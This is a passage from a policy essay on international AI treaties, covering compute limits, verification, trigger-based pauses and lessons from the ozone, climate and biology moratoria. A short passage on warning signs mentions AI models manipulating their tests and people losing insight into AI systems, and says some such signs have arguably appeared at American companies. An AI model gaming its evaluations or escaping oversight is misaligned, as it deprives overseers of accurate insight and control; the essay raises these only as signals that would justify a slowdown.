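Better algorithms weaken the treaty's limit on computing even if nobody hides any chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a legal run after five years would achieve what takes about 180 times as much computing today, an amount well above California's threshold. The treaty's technical body could lower the limit to compensate, but an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could then reach the new limit in about ten days. A cap on computing provides a delay of several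 years at most unless the ban on research also works, and the research ban is the part of the treaty that inspectors are least able to check.

Much of the equipment for verifying an agreement does not exist yet either. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But many of these technologies still need to be built and tested against determined attackers. Governments could pay for that work now, before agreeing on any limit. If they wait until they are negotiating one, there may not be enough time to finish it.

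### Slower development, shared laboratories and warning signs

An international agreement could also slow AI development instead of halting it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, calls such a slowdown "Plan A". A strong international agreement would mostly remove the pressure to race for perhaps ten years, and developers would continue carefully while spending heavily on safety and security. Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would let researchers study the stronger models that they will eventually have to control, but it is harder to verify. Inspectors would have to judge whether each permitted training run is the right one, whereas under a ban they would only need to find out whether a large run is happening.

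Other proposals are modelled on nuclear institutions. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and test for compliance. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group Control AI, proposes a 20-year prohibition on superintelligence, a commission to set and enforce rules, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a joint international laboratory to do advanced research under supervision.

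Governments can either inspect dangerous AI work or own it jointly, the same choice they faced over atomic energy in 1946. They would give up less under inspection, but the managers of a joint laboratory would know exactly what their own staff were doing, and scientists in rival countries would have a reason to take part. However, whoever controlled the laboratory, or stole its work, would have the most powerful AI in the world. The IAEA has never faced this risk because it only carries out inspections.

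In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, proposes that the two countries agree beforehand on warning signs, and slow or pause specified work when these appear, instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research without human help, models manipulating their tests, a sharp rise in computing, or people losing insight into what the systems are doing. Governments that disagree about censorship and military force could still accept such a pact, because neither gains from losing control of its own AI systems.

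The advantage of triggers is that nobody gives up anything until there is evidence of danger. But most of Wagman's signs appear inside companies, where foreign inspectors are least welcome, whereas chips and power lines can be counted from outside. The signs also have to appear early. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, leaving little time to argue about whether a threshold has been crossed.

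A more awkward problem is that some of the signs have arguably already appeared at American companies, in the Claude agents' research project and the Hugging Face attack. A pact based on these signs might require American companies to slow down first, which would give China reason to favor it and the US government reason to set the thresholds higher.

### Agreement without trust, or a lead first

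Wagman's central claim is that countries can cooperate without trusting each other if cheating is likely enough to be detected and the loss from getting caught is large enough. Let d be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating successfully, and L the loss from getting caught. A government that cares only about these should comply when d × L is greater than (1 − d) × G. If G and L are both 10, it should comply when the chance of detection is above 50 percent. If it thinks superintelligence would make it dominant and raises G to 100 while L stays at 10, the chance of detection has to be above about 91 percent. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy its makers would set G very low, or below zero, and would comply with hardly any inspection.

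So the two governments' beliefs about what they would gain from superintelligence matter as much as inspections do. If each became convinced that a superintelligence built in haste would be as dangerous to its own country as to its rival, an imperfect inspection system could be good enough. This is one reason to value the dialogue on risks, even though it places no limits on either side.

Wagman used to lead a group at the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The organization has no treaty or police, but its members review each other's laws and publish a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, which banks treat with more suspicion. Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates all reformed their systems and got off the list. This is good evidence that governments can enforce shared standards on one another, but the list has worked mainly on countries that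 need access to foreign banks. The United States and China, the two countries that an AI agreement most needs to restrain, have never been on it.

The opposing view is that democracies should secure their lead before they negotiate. Amodei argued for this "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain a military advantage, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Bessent similarly calls the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

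The argument has real strengths. An agreement might collapse, and it would then matter who was ahead. A secret American project would probably be easier to expose than a secret Chinese one, because the United States has a free press, courts and company employees who talk. The Soviet biological weapons program shows what a closed state can hide when nobody inspects it. A government with a lead also has room to be cautious, and it can offer to ease the chip controls in return for inspection.

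But a lead is only useful for safety if the leader eventually slows down, and the same reasoning can always justify delaying the slowdown a little longer. The strategy's supporters also tend to overlook how chip controls could undermine a later agreement. Chinese officials who watch the United States restrict their chips may conclude that an offer to freeze AI is another way to keep China behind, as the Soviet Union concluded about the Baruch Plan. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy legally, because they were building their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. Once they catch up, the United States will have less to offer, and inspectors will have to trace chips from factories that only China controls.

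A country in second place may have reason to accept a freeze. If China expected to lose the race, a treaty that stopped the leader would be worth more to it than its chance of catching up. The American government has more to give up, so its reluctance may be the larger obstacle. Agreeing on who moves first would be easier than in the 1946 talks on atomic energy, because both sides could stop large training runs on the same day and admit inspectors to the same number of sites. Neither would have to destroy its best models or open its territory before the other acted.

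The two positions therefore partly overlap. A government can protect its lead while it pays for verification research, agrees on what counts as an incident and tests inspection methods at a few sites. The disagreement begins when inspection is good enough to use and the leader still has to decide whether to stop. Amodei wants agreements with authoritarian states only as far as they can be verified, so better verification should move him toward a treaty, but it would not sway someone who thinks democracies must win outright.

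### A treaty between two powers

Even a perfect agreement between the United States and China would exclude most of the people it affects, because the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's population. A halt would protect everyone else from a catastrophe they could not have prevented, but the two governments would also be deciding, without consulting them, how long they waited for better medicines and which models they could build. The nuclear powers did something similar in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many countries that renounced the bomb still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

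Defenders of a two-power treaty can reply that the alternative is a race between the same two countries, which would put everyone else in more danger and still give them no say. That is a good argument for starting with two countries, but a weaker one for letting them set the rules permanently. The MIRI draft at least invites other states to join. A fairer version could let all members review the limits after a few years, and share the benefits of permitted AI with countries that give up building their own. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to be heard in the talks, although the Chinese government has not proposed giving those countries a vote on what the two powers do.

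A few other countries could insist on a say because the supply of chips depends on them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. Inspectors could not track chips from the factory without these countries' cooperation. Most countries have no comparable leverage, and the UN is still the only forum where their governments have a vote.

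## The ozone and climate treaties

Every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, yet greenhouse gas emissions are still near their record high. Ozone loss and climate change are both externalities of ordinary products such as refrigerators, spray cans, gasoline and electricity. The results differ mainly because giving up ozone-destroying chemicals cost much less than cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and because staying out of the ozone treaty put countries at a disadvantage.

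### How governments phased out CFCs

Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. When the ozone layer thins, skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage become more common, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The main cause of the thinning was gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift into the upper atmosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them up and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone with the help of icy clouds over Antarctica, according to the US ocean and weather agency (NOAA, 2026). The reactions don't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

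The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this danger in 1974. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic base had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without final proof, shortly before aircraft measurements tied the ozone hole to chlorine.

The first limits required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, which would not have been enough to heal the ozone layer. But the treaty lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. Members try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. The decision binds everyone, including those who voted against it. At Copenhagen in November 1992, members brought the end of CFC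 production in industrial countries forward to 1996. The UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that the new limits bound all parties from September 1993, ten months later. Adding a new chemical is slower because each country has to ratify the change.

The treaty also barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside it. Later rules stopped members from selling CFCs to those countries or importing refrigerators that contained them, so a country that stayed out would lose customers as well as suppliers.

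Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still refused to join until 1990, when the richer members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. In November 2026, members gave the fund $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million in unspent money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is about $230 million a year. In 2024, rich countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year for climate action in poorer countries by 2035, more than a thousand times as much.

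### Why DuPont and the United States wanted controls

The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and fought regulation for more than a decade. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while most of Europe carried on, and the US government now faced a lawsuit seeking further regulation. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's foreign rivals too. DuPont knew how to make substitutes, but they cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still available. It had cut back its research on them around 1980 for that reason. A common rule created a market for the substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply.

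Chemists knew of promising substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, but companies developed them on a large scale because they expected controls. The existence of substitutes therefore only partly explains why the ozone problem was easy to solve.

The United States had an even stronger reason to act. In 1988, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that following the treaty would cost the country $21 billion. It estimated that Americans would gain about $3.6 trillion if other members also complied, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut its CFCs alone. These estimates count benefits over more than a century and depend heavily on the value placed on future lives. But even if the $1.4 trillion estimate was ten times too high, the benefits of acting alone would have been more than six times the cost, so the United States did not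 face a prisoner's dilemma.

### The recovery of the ozone layer

Members have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. A 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of this year.

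A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades (WMO (2026)), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds, and says the hole would have been larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

A more serious problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that leaks of these chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that leaks and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade.

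Scientists can check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one type of CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. But the method has limits. Countries still report much less of the gas HFC-23 than scientists find in the atmosphere. In November 2026 members agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more research. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The existing network is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

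HFC-23 is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of gases that includes many replacements for CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to them, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Members therefore used the ozone treaty to reduce a climate problem, although only for a small group of industrial gases.

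### From Kyoto's targets to Paris's pledges

Carbon dioxide has proved much harder to control because fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. In the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrial countries, which promised to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted them or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it but was on course to miss its target, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger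 cuts in the next period, but it could avoid that penalty by leaving, as Canada did.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). One estimate put Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion and its benefit to Americans at $12 billion. The benefit was small partly because the targets covered only a few years and left out most future emissions. Even so, a government that cared only about its own citizens would have had an obvious reason to sign the Montreal treaty and reject Kyoto.

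By the 2009 Copenhagen summit, China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter. China would not accept binding limits, and the US Senate would not accept a treaty that didn't bind China. The Paris Agreement of 2015 got around this by letting each country write its own pledge. Countries have to submit a new pledge every five years, but the agreement doesn't penalize them for missing it. President Barack Obama could therefore join without a Senate vote, and later presidents could leave without one. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month, the Trump administration also announced it would withdraw from the 1992 convention.

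According to UNEP's latest figures, current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges would reduce this only to 2.6°C (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026)). The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but UNEP now considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable. To return to that level by 2100, countries would need to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to the UNEP text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Their new pledges add up to cuts of 11 to 15 percent.

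The Paris Agreement has probably done some good. Forecasts before it were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But solar and wind power also grew faster than the most optimistic forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the agreement.

### Why a voluntary coalition stops at three

The economist Scott Barrett offered an explanation for these weak results in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Countries can always refuse to join a treaty, so it has to make joining worthwhile for each of them. Treaties that rely on goodwill tend to attract few members or require little of them.

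An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each of 100 countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 2.5, and that each country's cut gives every country a benefit of 1. A country would pay 2.5 to gain 1 by acting alone, so it does nothing. If all 100 countries cut their emissions, each gets a net benefit of 100 − 2.5, or 97.5.

Suppose some countries form a coalition and do whatever is best for its members as a group. A coalition of two would not cut, because each cut costs 2.5 and brings the pair only 2. A coalition of three would cut, and each member would gain 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and the country that left would gain nothing, so all three stay.

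A fourth country has no reason to join. It would get 4 − 2.5, or 1.5, as a member, but it gets 3 as an outsider without making any effort. The coalition therefore stays at three members and achieves 3 percent of what full cooperation would. Each of the 97 outsiders gets six times as much as each member.

Members of a full coalition could threaten to start polluting again if anyone left. But a country gains only 1.5 by leaving, and each of the other 99 would lose 96.5 by carrying out the threat, so the threat is not believable. If cuts cost more, the coalition would be larger but have much less to gain. At a cost of 98.5 per cut, it would hold at 99 members, but full cooperation would be worth only 1.5 to each country.

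### Trade penalties and Nordhaus's climate club

Barrett thinks Montreal's trade restrictions helped it avoid this trap. To see how, suppose that each pair of countries also trades, which is worth 0.1 to each partner, and that coalition members refuse to trade with outsiders. The table shows what one country gets by joining or staying out.

| Other countries already in | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
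|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −9.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −8.1 | 2.7 |
| 58 | 56.5 | 58 | 52.4 | 52.2 |
| 99 | 97.5 | 99 | 97.5 | 89.1 |

With a trade ban, the last country to join raises its payoff by 8.4, so full cooperation is stable. The threat is also believable, because excluding one country lowers each member's payoff by only 0.1. But a small coalition hurts itself more than it hurts outsiders, since it gives up most of the world's trade. A country does better by joining only after 58 others have joined. The ban therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which countries will join if they expect enough others to. Montreal's negotiators dealt with this by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

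The ozone treaty's history fits this theory but cannot prove it, because members offered poorer countries money at about the same time as they threatened to restrict trade with them. A similar trade ban would be impractical for carbon dioxide, since nearly every product takes some fossil fuel to make.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty. Members of a club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small, uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders. In his model of 15 regions, a tariff of a few percent was enough to sustain a large club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff could not bring every region in.

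World trade rules would probably have to change to allow such a tariff, and a large outsider might retaliate instead of joining. The club's founders would also impose a price on countries that had no vote on it. Since January 2026, the European Union has run a narrower experiment, charging importers for the carbon released in making goods such as steel and cement. Turkey, which exports heavily to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. India and China have objected that the charge unfairly protects European industry.

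### Ostrom's case for many centers of decision

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought it was a mistake to wait for a global treaty. She had spent decades studying communities that managed shared resources without privatizing them or handing them to the state. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. If someone took a spot out of turn, the fisher whose turn it was would find them there.

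In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom extended this to the atmosphere. Cities, companies and countries often gain locally from cutting emissions, through lower energy bills or cleaner air. They can try different policies and copy what works, and people who trust one another cooperate more than narrow self-interest would lead them to. She acknowledged that a factory might move to a place with looser rules and that some places would free ride on others' efforts. But she argued that many overlapping efforts would achieve more than waiting for a single global one, and that they could build the trust a global treaty needs.

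Solar power is probably the best evidence for her view. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese companies later built enormous factories with government support. Solar panels became about 90 percent cheaper in the 2010s, although no treaty required this. In Barrett's example, if the cost of a cut fell from 2.5 to 0.9, every country would cut for its own benefit and no coalition would be needed.

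But local action is a poor defense against a harm that one defector can cause alone. If a single careless laboratory could release a deadly virus or an uncontrollable AI, a thousand careful cities and companies would not make up for it. Local action does help against climate change, because every ton of carbon dioxide avoided reduces the damage a little. UNEP estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C to its warming forecast, which is a lot for one country but does not cancel what the others do.

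Countries have sometimes overcome a problem of this type. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it survived, so the campaign to eradicate it had to succeed everywhere. It did, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. Richer countries helped pay for vaccination in poorer ones, and no government wanted to keep the disease at home. With a dangerous technology, by contrast, the holdout may be a powerful state that wants the technology everyone else has given up.

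### Comparing AI with CFCs and carbon dioxide

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few large chemical companies | Billions of people and companies | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | On sale within a few years of the treaty | Cheap for much electricity, harder for flights and cement | Narrower AI for some uses, none for the power superintelligence might bring |
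| Visible harm | A hole that scientists measure every spring | Rising temperatures and more heat waves | Limited incidents so far, no global catastrophe |
| Cost of restraint | Small | Large, but falling | Possibly huge, in lost profits, military advantage and medical progress |
| One defector | Adds some damage | Adds some damage | Might cause the whole catastrophe |

AI is most like the ozone case in having few producers. Governments can find the frontier companies, and a rule covering all of them would be much simpler than one covering every car and power station. DuPont's case also suggests that a company's commercial interest in a common rule is a weak reason to reject it. This is relevant to the complaint that Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic.

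But DuPont, which supported the ban on CFCs, had substitutes to sell. A company that gives up superintelligence could still earn money from narrower systems that design drugs or write software, and it might support a ban if it expected to lead that market. Narrower systems would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for military power.

It is also less clear with AI that a country would gain by acting alone. The United States could prevent skin cancer among Americans by cutting its own CFCs, even if other countries did nothing. Halting American AI development would protect Americans from accidents caused by American companies, which matters while those companies are ahead. If a Chinese company later built the same dangerous system, most of that protection would be lost. The more risk a government sees from its own companies, the more the AI case resembles ozone.

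Trade penalties might work better for AI than for carbon, because the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could sell them only to countries that accept inspections. But an AI treaty could fail because one capable country stayed out, whereas in Barrett's example 99 percent participation would nearly solve the climate problem. The penalty would have to persuade that country to join before it could make its own chips.

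## Research moratoria agreed by biologists

Governments signed the ozone treaty 13 years after chemists first warned about CFCs. Biologists have sometimes stopped dangerous work within months and without a treaty, because the people able to do the work agreed to wait. In 1974 they postponed some of the first experiments in genetic engineering, and the pause held. In 2015 leading biologists said nobody should create gene-edited babies yet, but three years later one scientist announced that he had. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of an organism that does not exist yet.

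### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague warned Berg that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years the technique had become much easier, and other laboratories were making similar plans.

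The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the problem. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would let bacteria make new toxins or resist more antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. For a third type, which used other animal DNA, they asked only for caution. The 11 signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines.

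Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light.

In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end the pause. They included 16 reporters and four lawyers. Most participants wanted the work to resume, provided that the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment and a group of experiments that should still wait:

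| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or birds in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
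| High | Making a dangerous human germ resistant to more drugs | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, or toxin genes | Nobody should do this yet |

The conference's most useful idea was to use bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory, which should die even if human error lets them past the walls and airlocks. Participants thought these bacteria could make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, which let them agree to resume experiments whose risks they still could not measure.

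In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that made this advice a condition of its grants. It named the four levels P1 to P4. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their funding, but the rules did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

The dangers turned out to be smaller than Berg's committee had feared. Tests suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not settle in the human gut, and NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the affair as an overreaction. But the signatories could not have known in 1974 that the dangers were smaller than feared, and the full pause lasted only seven months. The guidelines are still in force, although in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, with less red tape for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

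### Why the pause held

Only a few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The letter's signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the key technique and had the most to gain from continuing. When the leaders of a field hold back, others have less reason to fear falling behind. Most American laboratories also depended on the same public funder, so scientists who ignored the letter risked future grants as well as their reputations.

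There was little money to be made from recombinant DNA when biologists agreed to pause some of the research. At Asilomar, Berg and colleagues noted that the technique had no practical application yet. Biologists who waited gave up a few months' lead in publishing, far less than the AI company staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 were asking their employers to risk.

This situation did not last long. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Three groups were soon racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted to using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again. A Harvard team had to take its work to a high-containment laboratory in England. Genentech succeeded first, using artificial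 DNA, which the guidelines did not cover. The rules survived, but a voluntary pause would have been much harder to arrange in 1977 than in 1974.

### The residents' review board in Cambridge

In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory there. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created a nine-member Experimentation Review Board. Several members worked in public health, but none was a research scientist.

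The board spent about four months studying the subject and questioning scientists on both sides, and the council extended the moratorium while the board worked. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions. The council passed this into law a month later. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city required that laboratory technicians sit on the committees overseeing the research and that people doing the research receive safety training. The law also covered privately funded work, which NIH could not regulate, and banned P4 experiments.

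The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". Losing sides rarely praise the people who ruled against them, so Wald's praise is good evidence that ordinary residents can handle a technical question if they have time to study it.

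But the board's decision applied only to Cambridge. An escaped microbe could have spread beyond the city, and Harvard's rivals elsewhere could continue their research. Asilomar had also made the board's job easier by producing rules that the board could accept and strengthen. The job would have been harder if the experts had wanted to hide what they were doing.

### Germline editing and He Jiankui

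Editing the DNA of a human embryo changes the germline, so the resulting person can pass the changes on to children. A technique called CRISPR made such editing much easier from 2012. In March 2015, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another veteran of Asilomar, discouraged any attempt to edit the human germline in patients while society discussed it. That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use.

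Nobody had the job of deciding whether these conditions had been met. In 2017, a committee of the US national academies said trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited that report in support of his project. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The babies had no medical need for this, because doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection.

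Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and He's university dismissed him. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally and found that he had forged ethics documents. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. The punishment probably deterred others, but three children had already been born from the experiment.

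A few American scientists knew of He's plans before the births. Some advised him against the project, but none stopped it, and the 2015 statement gave them nobody to report him to.

In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for governments to adopt a temporary moratorium on creating gene-edited children. Other scientists preferred strict regulation, partly because they feared that a moratorium would be hard to lift. By 2025, investors had put about $30 million into Preventive, an American startup studying whether embryo editing can be made safe. Biologists who want to keep this pause going now face commercial pressure that was mostly absent in 1974.

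### The unilateralist's curse

The problem that He exposed is what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) describes a group in which any member can take some action alone. If the action is harmful, whether it happens depends on the member who most overestimates its value. A larger group is therefore more likely to do harm, even if each member is careful and means well.

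Suppose that each of n scientists has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful experiment to be worthwhile. One scientist refrains with probability 1 − p. If they judge independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of scientists | Chance that someone acts if p is 5% | Chance that someone acts if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
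| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

With 50 scientists, each would have to err less than about once in a thousand times to keep the overall risk below 5 percent. Persuasion alone is unlikely to make people that reliable. The formula overstates the danger if scientists tend to make the same mistakes, as people who read the same papers often do. He Jiankui's case also fits it only roughly, since he wanted fame as well as a good outcome, and he hid the work from people who might have corrected him.

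Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares the 1974 pause with a 1939 appeal, made before the Second World War, in which a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and this first attempt at secrecy collapsed.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to others' restraint, or let the group decide. One objection is that the lone actor is sometimes right. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on in vitro fertilization (IVF), and prominent scientists attacked it as unethical. The two men found private money, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. If they had deferred to their colleagues, they might have delayed a treatment that has since helped millions of families.

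The two cases differ mainly in how bad a mistake could be. A failed IVF attempt would have harmed a few people who had agreed to take part, while an escaped organism could harm people everywhere and might be impossible to recall. Deference makes much more sense in the second case. Even there, if a group requires everyone's agreement, one stubborn member can block something useful.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

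Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop such an organism. They said nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs.

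Several of the authors had once hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, where one of them works. Public funders had encouraged that goal. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to such a project in 2019, and that Chinese and European agencies paid for related work. The authors do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years.

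Funders and international bodies have responded quickly but have mostly issued advice:

- Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder in Britain, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
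- The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.
- An American and a Chinese arms control group jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created", according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter.

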